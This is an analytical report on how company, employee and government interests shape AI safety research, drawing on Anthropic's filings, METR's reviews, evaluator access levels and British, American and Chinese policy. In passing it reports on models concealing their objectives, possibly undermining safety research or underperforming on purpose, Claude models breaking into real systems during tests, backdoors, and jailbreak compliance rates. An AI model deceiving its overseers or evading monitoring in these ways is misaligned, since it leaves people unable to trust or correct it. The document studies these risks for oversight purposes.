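Companies sometimes publish findings that could hurt them, as OpenAI did when it linked heavy use of ChatGPT to signs of dependence. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It added that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine.

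This is an unusual warning to give prospective shareholders. But American law penalises companies that hide important risks from investors, so a warning in a stock market filing is weaker evidence of openness than a research paper that nobody required. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

Employees can also push a company away from its short-term interest. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that top AI researchers have great leverage because they are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers,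 and the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition for "pacing the frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns.

OpenAI told Curi that its policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Executives were also responding to a political backlash, so staff pressure may have been only one cause of the changes. The company's tolerance also had limits, and in early October it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. All the concessions Curi describes concern politics and regulation, so they aren't evidence that staff won more chips or people for neglected safety research, though staff could use the same leverage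 for that.

The pressure also makes it harder to tell whether a company funds safety research out of conviction or self-interest. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. If so, safety research can help a company recruit even when it doesn't improve the product, and a company indifferent to safety would still fund some of it.

### Would the research differ without the commercial stake?

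The invention of RLHF is poor evidence that commercial interests shaped the agenda. Christiano and colleagues had a safety reason for it years before anyone sold a chatbot, and they could test it on video games, so researchers with no products to sell would also have had good reasons to pursue it. The amount of work on human feedback since then is harder to explain without companies' commercial interest, because each improvement to the method also improved their products. But successful methods attract researchers in any field, and academics have adopted this one too.

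Cases in which safety would cost a company money are more revealing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026 reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The timing fits commercial interest, since a promise to pause barely restricts a company until a model comes close to the threshold. It also fits a sincere belief that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. The institute campaigns on these risks and chose reviewers who share many of its concerns, so their verdict deserves some caution. The change could still affect research. If failing a test no longer commits a company to anything, the test is less likely to stop a release, and managers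 have less reason to pay for a better one.

The superalignment team is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had already called the problem urgent and hired people to work on it, so a lack of interest or researchers can't explain why the team was short of chips. But OpenAI's leaders may have lost confidence in the team's projects, or in the team's leaders after Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The episode suggests that commercial priorities reduced one line of safety research at one company, though it doesn't show by how much.

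Companies' records could show more clearly whether commercial interest affects which safety projects they approve. An outside reviewer could collect all of a company's internal requests for computing power over a year and have independent researchers rate each project's value for safety without knowing whether it was approved. If the company approved projects that would also improve its product more often than projects that were equally valuable for safety but wouldn't, commercial interest would be the most likely explanation. Anthropic's accounts already separate the computing power used to serve paying customers. A separate figure for safety research would also be useful if someone outside the company could check what it included.

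## Who may study the models and publish the results

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety work. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR couldn't answer the question without Anthropic's records.

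### Three levels of access for outside evaluators

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can grant or withhold: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Evaluators can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send requests and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. The developer may also supply a version that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, which helps evaluators tell whether the model is unable to do something or has only been trained to refuse.

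Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and permission to fine-tune it (train it further on the evaluators' own examples). Evaluators may also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model begins to answer a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators who see only the answers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Evaluators who also see the probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to begin its answer with particular words, without waiting for those words to appear.

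White-box access lets evaluators examine and alter all of a model's internal calculations. They can look for problems that questioning the model often misses, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

A developer can share information such as the training data, the instructions and tools it gives the model, its own test results and its safeguards. Unless evaluators see all the test results, they can't easily tell whether the developer published only the most flattering ones.

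Time is often the scarcest of the three. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design a new test or rerun one that failed. They have to use existing tests, which cover dangers that somebody has already thought of.

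Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The questions in the table illustrate what each level makes possible.

| Level | What evaluators get | A question they could investigate | A question mostly out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, basic information, at least 20 business days | Can the model help with a cyberattack once its refusals are gone? | Does the model contain a backdoor? |
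| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and a detailed account of the company's test methods | How dangerous could a customer make the model by training it further? | Do the model's internal calculations suggest that it underperforms on purpose? |
| AL3 | AL2 plus white-box access, details of the training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days | Do the company's internal reports support its public claims? | How often does the model harm the people who use it? |

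In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that developers could already offer AL2 access without serious security risks. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Researchers who specialise in those methods mostly have to use open-weight models, and their results may not hold for the most capable commercial ones. If developers offer only black-box access, they make it easier to build a career on finding clever prompts than on examining a model's internals. This could change which methods the field uses, even if no developer intends it.

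### Records of how people use a model

Even AL3 does not include users' conversations, because Charnock and colleagues designed their taxonomy for tests of what a model can do. Users' conversations can show how often something happens and to whom. If one conversation in 100,000 turned dangerous, a researcher with 500 donated conversations would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing one. A company that searched 3 million, as OpenAI did in its study of emotional use, would expect to find about 30.

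Companies have good reasons not to give outside researchers records of users' conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and deleting their names doesn't always hide who they are. A developer can instead run a researcher's search on its own computers and return only the totals, but then the developer has to approve the question and the researcher has to trust that the search was done properly.

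Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can miss incidents in its own logs. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during three cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling material for METR, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

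These were records of tests and internal work rather than customers' chats, but the same difficulty applies to both. No outsider could have run either search, and the first missed an incident even though Anthropic wanted to find them all. Preparing the files for METR, an outsider, was enough to expose the error.

### Tests that the terms of service forbid

A researcher who has no agreement with a developer can still buy a subscription and test the public product, but the terms of service may forbid the test. In 2025 OpenAI's terms barred users from bypassing its safeguards, extracting answers automatically or using them to develop competing models. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking without the company's permission. A researcher could therefore lose her account for testing whether a chatbot's protections against weapons questions work.

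The ban on competing models could also affect research on whether a chatbot's flaws pass to a smaller model trained on its answers. A researcher studying this may have no product to sell, but her method resembles that of a company making a cheap copy, and she can't be sure how the developer would interpret the rule.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, enforced its rules in a dispute over copyright. In a January 2024 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen described getting the system to produce near-copies of film stills and well-known characters. Midjourney banned Southen's account while he was running these tests, then banned the new accounts he opened.

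Developers do need some such rules, because in a company's logs a researcher probing for instructions to make a pathogen can look just like someone who wants to make one. Some developers authorise tests through research programmes and rewards for reporting flaws, but choose who takes part. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that these programmes were a poor substitute for independent access, and that fear of account bans or lawsuits was discouraging good-faith research. They proposed a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish such work.

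### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has had much deeper access than the typical subscriber or academic. Its 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider's judgement can depend on material the public never sees.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report on the risk from models that automate research. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used the model, and METR found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested the model couldn't automate research in important fields. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

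Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) prompted two more reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

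Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable of doing great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

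The withheld examples changed METR's view of one safeguard, the monitoring, but not its verdict on the overall risk. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same verdict on weaker grounds, because they trusted the monitoring. The difference will matter more as models improve and Anthropic can no longer rely on their limited abilities.

The second review concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of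 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones.

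On the same day as that review, METR published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa, they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR had far more information than most evaluators get, but less access to those models than AL1 would provide.

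METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check the part of the reasoning that uses a combined score from many benchmarks. By that score, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

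According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

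Readers also have some reason to be wary of METR's assessment. METR took no payment from Anthropic for it, but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR disclosed all this itself, which is reassuring about its honesty but doesn't remove its incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

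Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. Six METR employees now work in the company's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

### Employees who want to publish

A company's own researchers may have all the access they need and still lack permission to publish. The best-known example is Google's 2020 dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. She had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of ever-larger language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from web text, and people's tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google already used language models in its search engine.

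Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper a day before its deadline. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

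Even if Dean's criticisms were fair, they might not have been the reason for the demand. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher at the time, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters reported that month that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics, and that managers had asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively in at least three papers. These accounts make commercial interest a more plausible explanation, but they don't prove why Google objected to Gebru's paper.

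Google tried to suppress "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," but the paper appeared in March 2021 and became one of the most cited in the field. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote it, founded an independent research institute. Any effect of the dispute on colleagues who stayed at Google is harder to trace.

OpenAI has strong reasons to want good news about AI's effect on the economy. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

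OpenAI disputed this account. A spokesperson said that the team's rigorous analysis helped the public understand AI's benefits and the disruption it might cause, and that the company had expanded this work since hiring its first chief economist. In an internal memo that *WIRED* quoted, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was itself putting AI into the world.

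Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it would give an economist a reason to hold back a finding on job losses until OpenAI had a remedy. The evidence for a change in policy comes largely from unnamed sources and former employees. OpenAI had also published its unwelcome results on emotional dependence earlier that year. A list of the economic studies the team proposed, finished and published would be better evidence than either side's account.

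### Telling a justified redaction from a convenient one

Some secrecy protects users' privacy or keeps attackers from learning how to get past a safeguard. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues warn that next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

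Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is harder to assess. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious concern for anyone who fears a race to build dangerous AI, since the least careful developer could use a published shortcut too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and we can't tell from the stated reason which motive mattered more.

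Secrecy can also slow safety work. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that rival companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from what they publish. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, thinks outsiders should have to trust only that evaluators are not lying, and should see enough evidence to form their own view of the difficult judgements. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

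An outsider who suspects a convenient redaction can ask what a rival or an attacker could do with the missing information. Estimates of algorithmic progress might well help a rival. A rough figure for safety's share of computing power would reveal little about building a better model, but it could embarrass a company that devotes less of it to safety than people assume. Anthropic may have had a good reason for dropping that check, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety, but Bot Mutiny doesn't report one.

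Anthropic could have written in August that the speed-up was about two and might be higher without giving away any method, so trade secrecy is a poor explanation for its choice of "less than two". METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Third, a reviewer with both versions of a report can check whether the redactions mostly make the company look better. Suppose 16 of 20 redactions hide evidence that would make it look worse. If each redaction were equally likely to hide favorable or unfavorable evidence, 16 or more would hide unfavorable evidence only about 0.6% of the time. But some legitimate redactions would also lean this way. Examples of failed monitoring are bad publicity, and a model or an intruder could also learn from them how to avoid detection. It would be fairer to compare the failures that Anthropic withheld with the successes it described in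 similar detail.

Only someone with both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic gave METR both versions of an earlier risk report in draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The February 2026 report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A subpoena would also let Congress see the next report without Anthropic's consent, which METR needs.

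## How state interests redirect safety research

States have powers that no evaluator has. Congress, for example, could subpoena METR's full report. Governments also fund safety research, regulate AI companies, buy AI for their own offices and use it in war. Each role gives them a different way to influence what researchers study.

A government chooses which research to fund much as a foundation does, but a minister can redirect an institute with a single speech, and voters can later remove that minister from office.

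When a state regulates AI, it creates demand for whatever research companies need to satisfy its regulators. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies that have seen officials stop a product will probably fund more research on the dangers those officials worry about, whether or not these are the most serious ones.

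A government can also redirect safety research through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gave any company that wanted federal contracts a reason to study political slant and how to measure it, even though it funded no research.

Armed forces care about what a model will refuse to do and how it behaves when an enemy tries to disrupt it. They also keep their records secret, so researchers can't request the logs of an air strike the way they can request transcripts from chatbot users.

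### Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore every kind of risk, including "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also said the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

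Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published before it took that name, partly supports him. It lists four priorities for testing: misuse (mainly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. Bias is not on the list, and criminal misuse was already part of the work on society. Ministers had therefore ruled out work on bias when the institute was already giving it little visible priority.

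Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that other parts of his department would handle bias, for instance through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals, so the new name did not exclude loss of control.

The renamed institute might even have welcomed the psychologist who wanted to study dependence on chatbots. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the name change, covers one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems and the effects of chatbots that seek a relationship with the user. It also introduces a programme on "societal resilience", which includes overreliance on AI and upheaval in the labour market. In April 2026 the institute published a study of flattery by language models and another on whether models would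 sabotage safety research. The published agenda is incomplete, however, because the institute keeps some of its aims and methods secret and says almost nothing about its work on dual-use science.

Critics were more concerned about what ministers had ruled out than about the old list of priorities. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on technology and society, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it was leaving out. A researcher who read the press release would have little reason to propose a project on bias to the government institute, which would then have no rejection on record.

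Ministers' reasons for the change are less clear. Kyle announced it at a security conference in Munich, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government used the same press release to promote an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. Ministers may have wanted to please the US government or attract AI companies, but they may also have believed that security was the institute's real strength, as its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it always had been.

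The institute's new name did not bring it more money, at least at first. In October 2025, DSIT (2025), Kyle's former department, planned to give the institute £66 million that financial year and £60 million in each of the next four, to "maintain current operations". That is a 9% cut before inflation, while the department's total research budget was due to grow in real terms. The annual £60 million, around $80 million, is also less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026.

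The large increase came a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If the government spread that evenly over the same four years, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £90 million. The package gave more to related security work, with £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects. It also included £10 million a year to study AI's effect on jobs. The planned biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a company less than their list price, but a laboratory that relies on them will find it easiest to study what those companies' models can do.

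By November 2026 the government was again talking about safety in the older sense. The institute warned in a public letter that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham said humans must always keep control of AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda. He had drawn on the institute's advice, so in this case state-employed researchers probably changed the state's priorities.

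### The American institute's new purpose

The US Commerce Department founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop safety tests and standards, including ways to authenticate AI-generated content. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, *WIRED* reported that the institute had removed all mention of AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its agreement with outside research partners. The institute had also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin, and had asked for research on reducing "ideological bias".

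In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to its announcement, the centre would continue to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make voluntary agreements with developers. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems, including searching them for backdoors, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. Resisting foreign regulation has more to do with American companies' sales than with any danger from AI.

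| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness and tracing AI-generated content, from the March agreement with research partners |
| Kept | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; autonomous systems; safeguards; influence on users | Chemical, biological and cyber tests; voluntary agreements with developers |
| Added | A criminal misuse team; later, societal resilience | Foreign models and possible backdoors; the state of international competition; opposition to foreign regulation |
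| Money | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year; another £120 million promised in October 2026 | Up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2024, with no public division by topic |

The American figure is too small and too general to show whether spending shifted when the name changed. The centre's publications are better evidence. In autumn 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that, under a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. It also measured how often the models repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The results may be accurate, and they are useful to anyone choosing a model. But the centre did not test for narratives favoured by the American government, which funds it and benefits from that choice.

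The American case is stronger evidence of state influence than the British one. The terms for research partners changed within weeks of a new president taking office, and no new result or method in that time had made fairness less worth studying. The officials may have sincerely believed that earlier safety work was a cover for censorship, but the research agenda would still have been different under another government.

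### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It still refused when a deadline passed in February 2026. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government more typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

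Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the department had relied on two procurement laws and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review its use of one of them. The company won the first case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found no credible threat behind it and concluded that the department was punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position during the contract talks (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*).

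*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, under her order, the Pentagon may still decide that Anthropic's limits make Claude unsuitable and choose another supplier. But it may not order other agencies to cut ties over the dispute, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

Anthropic lost the second case on 25 September, when the Washington appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). That court doesn't hear appeals from California, so its decision did not in itself overturn Lin's. But it kept Anthropic blacklisted from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), and the company was still weighing its options.

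The most direct link to research comes from a statement Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published during the February standoff. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said the company had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable but the department had not accepted. If his account is right, officials turned down a safety project on one of the two uses in dispute. They may have had other reasons, such as preferring to do the work themselves.

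Any wider effect on research is an inference. Many universities and laboratories hold defence contracts, and some of their researchers may have stopped using or studying Claude as a precaution. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration had also developed a filter for questions about nuclear weapons, and an order to cut ties could interrupt that kind of joint work. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and rival developers that hope for similar contracts may see less reason to publish evidence that their models are unfit for combat. However, the publicity could have led more academics to study the reliability of military AI. One way to check whether researchers avoided Claude to protect defence contracts would be to compare how quickly laboratories with and without defence funding moved away from it after February 2026.

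### Companies' turn to military work

Anthropic's refusal of two uses was an exception to a broader move toward military work among AI developers. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those bans and joined xAI and the French developer Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. The Index's reviewers called this an emerging source of harm, and the institute added military use to the practices it grades. American officials have also alleged that the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have military ties, which both companies deny.

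Anthropic came first in the Index overall but still drew criticism for "questionable military engagements". These included a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

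Amodei's answer matters for research as well as for responsibility. A developer can search millions of ordinary conversations for signs that its model causes harm, but he evidently could not do the same for a military operation. Safety researchers might want to know whether officers question a model's suggestions or simply approve them, since a human decision offers little protection if it is a formality. The military holds the records, so neither the company nor an outside evaluator can find out without its help. As companies sign more defence contracts, more of the highest-stakes use of AI will be hidden from researchers.

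### Political content and other Chinese priorities

The Chinese government's priorities are clearest in its product requirements. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the state. In 2024 the national standards committee TC260 set out tests for these duties. Its technical document lists 31 risks, of which eight cover forbidden content such as calls for separatism and nine cover discrimination. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions. Its model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

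Chinese developers therefore have to work out how to keep a model away from political subjects without making it useless. Some of the same techniques can stop a model from explaining how to build a weapon, so research that serves censorship may also improve safety. The Chinese tests also cover discrimination, which the British and American governments both removed from their institutes' work. But product rules are only indirect evidence about research, because a company can pass a test with existing methods and a university can study something else.

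Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) give a broader picture in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. They led the report for a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close links to China's internet regulator. Contributors came from state-owned telecoms companies, a government research academy, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and several foreign universities. The report does not represent any country's position, but it indicates what people close to the Chinese state can agree to publish.

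Qiao and colleagues consider the most pressing risks to be crime and other misuse, false or manipulated information, and failures of critical systems. They treat catastrophe as a longer-term concern because nobody yet understands well what could trigger it. Yet they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to keep the ability to shut a system down, which is close to what British officials want. In their survey of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. They acknowledge that military AI is important to the subject but exclude it as beyond the report's focus.

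### What researchers from 13 countries agreed on

Singapore's government brought Chinese and Western researchers together in May 2026 to agree on priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome as the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Contributors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also took part, as did an official from the EU's AI Office. No contributor is listed as working for the American centre.

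The contributors agreed on three urgent needs:

- ways to prevent misuse and to limit the damage when prevention fails, above all for cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent;
- safeguards for open-weight models;
- tests and controls that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it, or when developers use AI to supervise other AI.

They also made societal resilience a main area of research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control. The British institute had added a programme of the same name a year earlier. This agreement is good evidence that no single government invented these concerns. Chinese and American companies compete commercially and answer to rival states, so if both want better tests for models that hide their abilities, the simplest explanation is that both believe the danger is real.

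The process also favours topics that no participant would object to. The organisers drafted a text from the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments. Bengio and colleagues emphasise "areas of mutual interest", in which companies or countries can share findings with little harm to their competitive position, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. A question that threatened one participant's government or employer would be less likely to stay in the text.

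Concentration of power appears neither in the executive summary nor among the priorities that the Consensus lists for policymakers. Those priorities run from biological weapons to mental health and the oversight of automated AI research. Military use by states is missing from both as well. One reason may be that the Consensus covers only technical research and excludes policy. But some work on concentrated power is technical. AuditBench, for example, included models with a secret loyalty to a country. A method for detecting such loyalties would protect people against their own governments as well as foreign ones, which may make it harder for officials to endorse. (Whether obedient AI could help governments abuse their power is a separate question.)

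### What a state can do that a charity can't

The case for state involvement is that governments can pay for work with no commercial return and, unlike any foundation, can force companies to cooperate. Britain's Alignment Project is an example of such funding. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025, five months after changing its name from the AI Safety Institute, with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as intended. It offered grants of up to £1 million and invited proposals from fields such as game theory, cognitive science and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A company under pressure to release its next model has little reason to hire a complexity theorist whose work may take ten years to produce useful results.

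The project is also evidence that the focus on "security" did not push out long-term safety. Officials whose stated interest was protecting the country from attack still paid for research on AI systems that might escape human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries. Many of the researchers it funded would not otherwise have worked for the British state.

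But the project has had private backers from the start, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the enlarged fund. These companies already favoured alignment research, so the project contributes more through the disciplines and long-term questions it supports than through its choice of subject. A state that didn't need company money could more easily fund research that companies would rather nobody did, such as an independent study of how armed forces use their models.

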